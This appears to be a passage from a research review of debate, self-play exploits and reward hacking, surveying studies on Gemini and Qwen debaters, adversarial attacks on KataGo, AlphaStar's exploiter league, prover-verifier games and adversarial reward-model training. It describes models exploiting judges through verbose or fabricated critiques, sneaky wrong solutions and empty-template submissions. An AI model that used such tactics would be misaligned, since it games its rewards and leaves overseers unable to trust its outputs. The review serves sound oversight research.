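Bob gets the same reward for persuading the judge whether he found a real error or made one up. In early runs without a word limit, he exploited the judge's preference for long text and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Each critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. However, 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

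Telling Bob to be honest didn't work. One prompt described him as an "honest broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Another told him to present the best evidence against Alice. Training led to the same behaviour under both. Bob often conceded at first but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Training also overrode a prompt that told Alice to give wrong answers. She gave them at first but later solved the problems normally, because correct answers won more often.

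Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a worse outcome for the judge. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both solver and critic on the harder MATH competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Solutions improved more than they did without a critic, though less than with true answers as the reward. But the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results come from one random seed, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

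Solutions improved even as the judge's verdicts got worse because the solver learns from how much more reward right answers get than wrong ones, as it does with a judge that makes random errors. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 solutions, of which 80 are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fooled by the solver | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80 of 100 | 0.22 |
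| Judge bullied by the critic | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 43 of 100 | 0.23 |

The judge swayed by a critic that attacks everything is wrong more than half the time, yet it gives the solver a stronger training signal towards right answers. The attacks lower all the scores together, much like a fixed bias, so most of their effect cancels out. The signal disappears only if the critic wins every time. However, this judge would be much worse for a developer who also wants to trust its verdicts, for instance to check work after training.

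This also means the two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. The Qwen experiment measured how often the judge's verdict was correct, whereas Kenton and colleagues used the MCC. In the table, the judges differ greatly in how often they are correct but hardly at all in MCC.

Differences in task difficulty could also explain why the Qwen critic turned to false attacks. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which left few real mistakes to find. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 10% of debates if 90% of solutions are right, but up to 35% if 65% are right, as in the early stages of the Gemini training. An easy task therefore reduces the reward for honest criticism, which makes invented criticism relatively more rewarding.

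The judge's strength probably matters too. When the Qwen experimenters replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the starting Qwen model, rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge led Bob to make up quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the problem. The Qwen critic also had more room to persuade, with up to 768 tokens per turn, several times Bob's limit.

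Moving last can help either side. In the digit game, when the liar could change its story, the honest player won 81.5% of the time if it moved last and 67.4% if it moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%, so most of the advantage of moving last came from adapting a lie to what the opponent had already shown. The Qwen critic always spoke last, but so did Bob in the main Gemini experiment, so turn order alone can't explain the different outcomes. No experiment has varied the task, judge, word limit and turn order one at a time.

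Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at once, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed. They also considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected this because nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training Alice alone.

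### Whether the critic needs training

Bob's exploits came from training, which suggests using a critic that doesn't learn. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested how much a critic gains from optimisation, simulating training by selecting among samples instead of changing weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged every pair, and the group then varied how strongly it selected each side's samples for that side's success.

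When the judge scored solutions to programming problems without seeing critiques, choosing the highest-scoring solution raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique per solution removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems or on the other two tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

A better critic improves the judge's choice only when an ordinary critic leaves the wrong solution ahead. Suppose the judge alone scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8. An average critique lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.65, and the most damaging critique lowers them to 0.3 and 0.6. Both critiques put the right solution ahead, so the judge makes the same choice after either one.

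Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that Bob has to train alongside Alice. They based this on preliminary runs in which a frozen model criticised Alice. These runs did no better than training her alone, and some did worse.

The two findings are compatible if a frozen critic works only for a while. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together form one fixed evaluator with its own errors. Selecting from 20 solutions to a single problem may not exploit those errors, but thousands of training steps can, because the solver can learn a habit that works on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found signs that exploits generalise like this. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, rewards from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while rewards from the judge carried over only slightly less well. Their explanation is that a judge's error can be exploited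 on any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 problems, and the researchers say the tests could have missed small benefits from a better critic. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. Kenton and colleagues tested frozen critics only in a side experiment. A fuller test would train a solver against a frozen critic for as long as in the main debate runs and record whether and when the judge's MCC starts to fall.

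### When a judge can use a critic

Even a truthful critic protects the judge only if the judge can use the criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it unopposed. Their critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and they did not train any model on the verdicts. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. It also shows, among correct verdicts, how often the judge did its own checking.

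| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

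In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate cut these judges' rates of false positives, the errors a solver exploits, by 7 to 10 points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the last two, the comparison can't show whether one of them would be enough. There were also only five pairs, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the largest Qwen model, to 7.3 points.

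Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument after the first critique changed almost no verdicts. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Together with Kenton and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that a reply is worth adding when the judge is too weak to assess a critique without help, though it won't always help.

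The judge can be the bottleneck even when the critic can identify the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with the correct answers, keeping Alice's weights fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have rarely changed its verdict in response to Bob's arguments. Valid criticisms were also less useful because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so a judge that accepts the criticism may still have to solve the problem itself.

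Earlier work gives little sign that judges rely on rebuttal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the model to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training it as a consultant, which tries to persuade the judge without an opponent, produced no clear gain. But when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate. Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from seeing the case for both answers.

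Training with an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start, while the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tested successive versions of the models on a second judge that was not used in training. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, apparently because the consultants had learned more tricks that worked only on their own judge. This supports the idea that an opponent discourages exploitation, even if its rebuttals don't decide many verdicts.

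The judge in that study lacked information that the debaters had, so quotations were bound to help. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, an earlier paper led by Kenton, found that debate worked better than having the judge answer directly when the judge couldn't see the source text. The results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges who saw a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard only one side. Random guessing would score 50%, so debate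 mainly corrected people who started out misinformed, and many of them were still wrong afterward.

Results for language models varied widely. Without planted beliefs, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small Gemma-3-4B. The larger models started much higher than the people and had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues prompted half of the model judges to hold a false belief, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, but a developer can't assume that a particular model will judge better after hearing a debate.

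Another result gives reason to doubt that truth has an advantage in argument. After the debates, panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed their verdicts. Judges who were alone in holding the correct view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those who were alone in being wrong switched to the correct view 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with lone correct judges abandoning their view 18.7% of the time and lone wrong judges correcting theirs 25.8% of the time. These judges were arguing with each other under planted beliefs and had no reward for winning, so this is weak evidence about trained debaters.

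People may judge better when a debater points to something concrete. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts tended to be more accurate than those who gave other reasons, although the groups were small and some cases were easier than others. Similarly, a critic of a program can give the judge an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it, but a critic of a short story may have nothing comparable to offer. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect in such subjective tasks.

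### Flaws that are hard to point out

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always find the false half, but in other arguments a critic may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a claim into many parts and putting the flaw in one that is extremely hard to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest but complicated argument may look the same, so the judge can't simply reject whatever the critic fails to refute.

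Prover–estimator debate, a variant that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, removes the need to locate the flaw. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks the part it thinks the estimator has judged least accurately, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim simple enough to check. Suppose a claim depends on ten independent parts. An estimator that suspects one of them, but can't tell which, can give each a probability of 0.9. The chance that all ten hold is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the estimator can doubt the whole claim without identifying the false part. If the prover can't tell which part is false either, it can't gain an advantage by steering the debate away from it.

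The method's guarantees depend on an estimator whose probabilities match how often claims are true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. Larger language models checked the final claims. The estimator lost (y − p)² points on each claim, where p was its probability and y was 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Answering 0.5 every time would lose 0.25 points per claim.

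The estimator never became reliably calibrated. In a sample debate, its probabilities stayed near 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the source text. The prover often made claims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Its average reward stayed at or below about zero, and in the smallest model its behaviour barely changed.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what training can learn, and they argue that small models aren't the whole explanation. Their experiments don't support such a general conclusion. The smallest prover trained for at most 100 rounds and updated its weights only every fifth round, so it had at most 20 updates. The debates were shallow, the checks on final claims were noisy, and none of the problems contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Small models didn't learn the basic game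 under these conditions, but that leaves open whether the method would stop a capable debater from hiding a flaw. Testing that would require solutions with flaws of known difficulty, and an estimator that had already learned to give accurate probabilities on ordinary claims.

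## Flaws that self-play hides and dedicated exploiters find

A critic in a debate can only point out flaws that it recognises. If both sides of a contest rely on the same evaluator, they make the same mistakes, and the contest may never reach the cases that the evaluator gets wrong. Go programs are the clearest evidence of this, because the rules expose the mistake once an outsider finds it.

### One evaluator for both players

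In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing itself, with the same network playing both Black and White. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search uses both outputs to look ahead. Training adjusts the estimates to match the results of these games.

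Suppose such a network gives White a 95% chance of winning whenever White has a large ring-shaped group, although Black could always win by capturing the ring with the right attack. Black then avoids letting White form a ring whenever another line offers better odds, so rings appear only by accident, say in one game in 10,000. Even then, Black chooses its moves with the same network and finds the attack only one time in 20, so White wins 95% of these games, as the network predicted. The estimate is accurate for games between copies of the program but badly wrong against anyone who knows the attack.

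Training might correct the error only slowly even if Black always found the attack. White would then lose every game with a ring, and the squared error of the estimate would be 0.95², or about 0.9. Because rings appear in one game in 10,000, this adds 0.00009 to the average squared error. If that average is 0.1, correcting the mistake would reduce it by less than 0.1%.

An opponent from outside self-play can often force the rare case. Suppose a weak player loses every ordinary game against this program but knows the attack and, playing Black, can bring about a ring 90% of the time. It then wins 90% of its games, because the program's network rates the ring as nearly winning for White and the program doesn't resist.

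KataGo has a flaw that self-play hides. Its creator, David Wu, gives a simplified explanation in a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to count a group's liberties by following its stones in every direction until they end. The stones in a ring never end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the group surrounding it has 12. The ring will lose a race to capture, but a network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets 16 and predicts that the ring will win. The shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

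### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new network solely to beat KataGo, which stayed frozen. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. The adversary started from random weights and first played an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

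The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. They trained a second adversary against that program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring.

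Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary also loses to human amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo rather than to play Go well.

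Other Go programs have the same weakness even though they were trained separately, much as language-model judges share errors. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do. A Go expert on the team then learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used it to beat several more programs.

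Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. Wu had already seen several programs misjudge ring-shaped groups, but the adversary could force this error in almost every game.

### Defences and new attacks

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, have started from positions with rings. The second adversary soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

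Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and tested two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with large rings. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's summary of the work.

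| Program under attack | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
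| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the compute spent on KataGo, and every defence still lost to some new attack, which a developer who tested only against the old adversaries would have missed.

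The "gift" attack exploits a different error. KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. In a LessWrong comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that in these positions the network suggests the same moves and gives the same estimates of who is winning whether or not the rule applies. The developer also expects any one adversary to find one or two flaws, somewhat arbitrarily, and miss many others, because its reward gives it no incentive to search further once it is winning.

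The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration. Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on many rings still misjudged new variants. According to the log on KataGo's training site, the main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. We found no published attack on these newer networks, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

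### How AlphaStar's league looks for weaknesses

AlphaStar's designers included exploiters in its training. All twelve learners in its league started from networks trained to imitate human players. They then trained in three roles, which differed in their opponents and in when they were reset to the imitation network.

Main agents never start again. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the pool. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat. If there are none, they use these games for more self-play. For games against the pool, a main agent meets each past player with a probability proportional to

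(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that player and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 899 past players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. If it chose opponents at random, it would meet the exploiter in about 0.1% of these games and could almost ignore it. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the others' weights add up to about 2.25, so the agent meets the exploiter in about 26% of these games.

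A main exploiter normally plays the current main agents, but if it wins less than 20% of the time, it plays some of its games against earlier versions of them, mostly ones near its own level. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the system adds a frozen copy to the pool and resets the exploiter's weights to those of the imitation network. The main agents then train against the frozen copy, so the exploiter has to look for flaws again in opponents that are learning to counter its old strategy.

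League exploiters try to beat the entire pool. They join it under a similar 70% rule but have only a 25% chance of being reset, so some keep developing a strategy while others start afresh.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these roles in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races. They used Elo ratings to measure the main agents' strength and a second metric to measure how hard each league was to exploit, with higher scores meaning harder to exploit.

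| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games under the usual Elo formula. The comparison doesn't include a league with extra main agents instead of exploiters, so some of the gain could come from having more learners. A rating can also hide weaknesses. In another test, without exploiters, pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of agents that also played past opponents, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents.

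In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. The matches against humans can't confirm this, because AlphaStar played anonymously and opponents had little chance to study it. A harder test would be to freeze the final agent and train a new adversary against it, as in the experiments on KataGo.

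Exploiters also need enough training to threaten the main agent. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft league with far less computing power, in which exploiters on a shortened schedule could hardly catch up with the main agent. Their failure to beat it was therefore weak evidence that it had no flaws. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses when they had specific goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a fighting game, the best agents from league training had significantly higher ratings than those from independent learning. So did agents from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that repeatedly adds a policy trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones.

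### Language models as exploiters

Some recent language-model systems use parts of this design. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, against a defender. When the defender was a Qwen model, a standard automated attack called PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time after this training, compared with 37.2% after an earlier self-play method and 45.0% for the original model. GCG, an attack that uses unreadable strings of text, succeeded slightly more often after the new method than after self-play, at 25.3% compared with 23.4%. The two methods differ in more than their opponents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a dedicated attacker.

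In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro writes game strategies as code, each intended to beat a growing population of earlier ones. If the prompt shows only one opponent, the model can produce a strategy that beats that opponent but fails against others. Showing it five opponents encourages more general strategies. The language model isn't trained, and the game's rules decide who wins. Castanyer and colleagues do train language models, in a population of teachers and students, but programmed checks supply the rewards.

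These systems reveal flaws in players or defenders, not in the evaluator that judges them. AlphaStar's exploiters earned their reward by actually winning games. KataGo's adversary comes closer to revealing a flawed evaluator because it exploited errors in a learned one, but it could do so only because the final result under the rules of Go differed from that evaluator's estimate.

When a learned judge decides who wins, there is no separate check on its verdicts. An exploiter that beats a main agent may have found a flaw in the agent's work or a way to fool the judge, and the recorded result is the same either way. Copying AlphaStar's league without changing the reward could spread exploits. The system would add a frozen copy of the successful exploiter to the pool, main agents would meet it often because they lose to it, and the judge would reward them for using the same trick.

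### Rewarding an exploiter for the judge's errors

An exploiter aimed at the judge needs a reward for output that scores well with the judge and badly on a trusted check. If s is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and t is 1 when the output passes the check and 0 when it fails, a simple choice is

reward = s × (1 − t)

The exploiter earns nothing for a correct answer that the judge scores at 0.9, 0.1 for a wrong answer scored at 0.1, and 0.9 for a wrong answer scored at 0.9. If its reward were the judge's score alone, it would earn as much for the correct answer as for the convincing wrong one, and would be no different from an ordinary learner.

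*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses a second reward model in place of a trusted check. Its adversary gets a higher reward when the target model scores a response highly and the second model gives it a low score. This avoids the expense of human labels, but it can't reveal an error that both models make. Beigi and colleagues argue that this method will therefore miss many exploits when the reward models' training data has the same biases. Their Hacker searched for exploits more effectively, and reward models retrained on its output led to less sycophancy and less cheating on programming tasks than models retrained by the disagreement method.

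Beigi and colleagues' Hacker doesn't earn a reward for poor true quality either. It earns the reward model's score, with a deduction when the Auditor classifies its response as an exploit, so an excellent honest answer would also pay well. True quality enters through the Auditor's training examples. The good examples are responses that people preferred and that also passed task-specific checks. The bad ones come from the Hacker, and the method selects them with the formula

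S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how much higher the Hacker's response scores than the preferred response, relative to the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely two directions match in the reward model's internal representation: the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response, and the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated.

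Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, so G is 1. If the directions are unrelated, S is 1 and the response counts as a likely exploit. But if people preferred a confident summary, and the Hacker wrote an even more confident one that was false, C might be close to 1 and S close to 0. The selection would then miss an exploit that exaggerates something people liked, although a direct check of the facts would catch it.

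Some of AlphaStar's methods carry over to this task. The exploiter should have its own weights, and the other learners shouldn't train on its output. Starting it from the learner's current weights would focus the search on exploits that the learner is likely to reach, while starting it from another model could reveal different ones.

After a reset, an exploiter could find the same error in a frozen judge again, because the judge doesn't adapt to exploiters as AlphaStar's main agents do. Developers can prevent this by giving no reward for exploits they have already recorded. Lyu and colleagues did something similar in four training runs by automatically rejecting one of the known patterns, and each time the policy went on to exploit another. Wang and colleagues likewise found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick.

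### When the trusted check is expensive

One objection is that the developers lack a trusted check. If they could tell which answers were right, they could train on that information and wouldn't need the judge.

But training needs far more verdicts than an audit does. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs used 76,800 verdicts over 300 steps of 256 responses. At ten minutes per response, an expert would need 12,800 hours to check them all, but only about 33 hours to check 200. The objection holds for tasks that nobody can check, but not for tasks that are just slow to check.

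A few expensive checks are likely to find an exploit only if it is common among the outputs. If one output in 10,000 contains an exploit, developers would have to check about 30,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If an exploiter has trained until half of its outputs contain the exploit, checking five of them gives a 97% chance.

It is difficult to train the exploiter without checking everything it writes. One option is to check a random one in 20 of its outputs, multiply the rewards for those by 20 and give the rest zero. The average reward stays the same, but individual rewards vary much more, so learning is slower. A run of 76,800 responses would still require about 3,840 checks, or 640 hours of expert time.

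An easier option is to start from answers already known to be wrong. The exploiter could receive a maths problem with a wrong final answer and have to write a solution that the judge accepts. A program could confirm that the final answer hadn't changed, so every acceptance would be an error by the judge. This would find persuasive layouts, confident wording and plausible false steps, but not errors that occur only when the exploiter chooses its own answer.

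Lyu and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that a small audit is enough. Their measure of exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to take hold, and it needed only 4,000 responses sampled from the policy, about 5% of the number used in a full run. However, they already had a list of patterns that a program could recognise, whereas a dedicated exploiter has to find patterns that nobody has listed.

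In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. The audit also didn't predict this change. Developers would therefore need to repeat the search during training, and a single exploiter that finds nothing is weak evidence that the judge is safe.

An imperfect check can also reward the exploiter for correct outputs. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs with high scores from the judge, 10 are real exploits and 990 are correct, and the check wrongly fails 2% of the correct ones. The check then fails about 30 outputs, of which about 20 are correct. The exploiter would earn most of its early reward from the check's mistakes and might learn to cause more of them. Running a second, independent check on the 30 failed outputs would remove most of these false finds.

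Tasks such as writing short stories are harder, because careful readers may disagree about which story is better. Developers could search for exploits on maths problems and then test whether the same habits raise the judge's scores for stories. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments are somewhat encouraging, since exploits learned on some maths problems carried over to others. But a search on maths problems would be unlikely to reveal that a reward model gives higher scores to stories containing the word "galactic", so somebody would still have to read the stories to find flaws like that.

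## Repairing the judge with the exploits learners find

A judge keeps rewarding an exploit until someone changes the judge. That first requires identifying the exploit with something other than the judge, because exploits and good work can both score highly.

In *Debate as Reward* (2026), finding, recognising and removing an exploit were separate steps. A language model learned to propose scientific ideas, and a judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then climbed to almost the maximum by the eleventh. The model had learned to submit an empty template containing the words "your answer here". The judge had the real abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading outputs with full marks, and then modified the judge.

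Retraining a judge without first identifying which outputs are exploits can make it worse. Suppose that of 100 top-scoring outputs, 70 are good and 30 are exploits. If developers label all 100 as bad, 70% of the new labels are wrong, and the judge learns to reject good work. Every repair method therefore depends on a reliable source of correct labels.

### Prover–verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a judge on exploits that a model produced for the purpose. The judge, a small language model called the verifier, scored solutions to school maths problems. A program determined whether each solution was correct by comparing its final answer with the known one. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in two roles, using the same weights for both. Its task was to get the verifier to accept correct solutions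 in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

Each round had three steps:

1. The experimenters trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. In the first round, the solutions came from the original prover. Later rounds added solutions from all the earlier provers.
2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover against it, starting again from the prover's original weights and using a separate set of problems.
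3. They stopped when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones, and added the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data.

The reward depended on how far a solution's score was above its batch average. A wrong solution two points above average earned 2 points in the sneaky role but would have lost 2 points in the helpful role. Any solution that scored below average lost 1 point in either role.

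The sneaky role needed more training steps to fool each new verifier. Sharing weights with the helpful role might have slowed it down, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all of these attacks for 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes more easily.

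The reward also had to prevent a shortcut. When one version gave more weight to whether a solution fitted its role, the sneaky role succeeded faster between the first and third rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

Another version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of solutions were correct, and the program then labelled the solutions to train the next verifier. Exploitation generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Exploits from ordinary training can therefore help repair a judge if something other than the judge can label them.

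Under this method, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this loss by splitting the work between two models. One learned to solve the problems, and the other learned to rewrite the solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method. The verifier was again harder to fool in the second round, but Kim and Lee ran only two rounds.

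### Disagreement between reward models

Where no known answers can supply the labels, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses disagreement with a second reward model instead. When the target model scores a response above average, the adversary's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's and λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 2 and 1 earns −8, while one that scores 1 and −2 earns 21. The adversary therefore looks mainly for responses that the second model considers terrible.

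The method keeps the responses with unusually large disagreement, pairs each with an ordinary response and labels the ordinary one as better. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, trains a new reward model from scratch and repeats the search.

Disagreement is a useful indicator of quality only when it is large. It had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's responses. People and two language models also judged whether the adversary's responses were worse than the ordinary ones, and the table shows how often each confirmed an attack.

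| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Developers who relied only on Llama 405B to check the 70-billion-parameter model would have dismissed most of the exploits that people recognised. The exploits were crude. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to text without punctuation.

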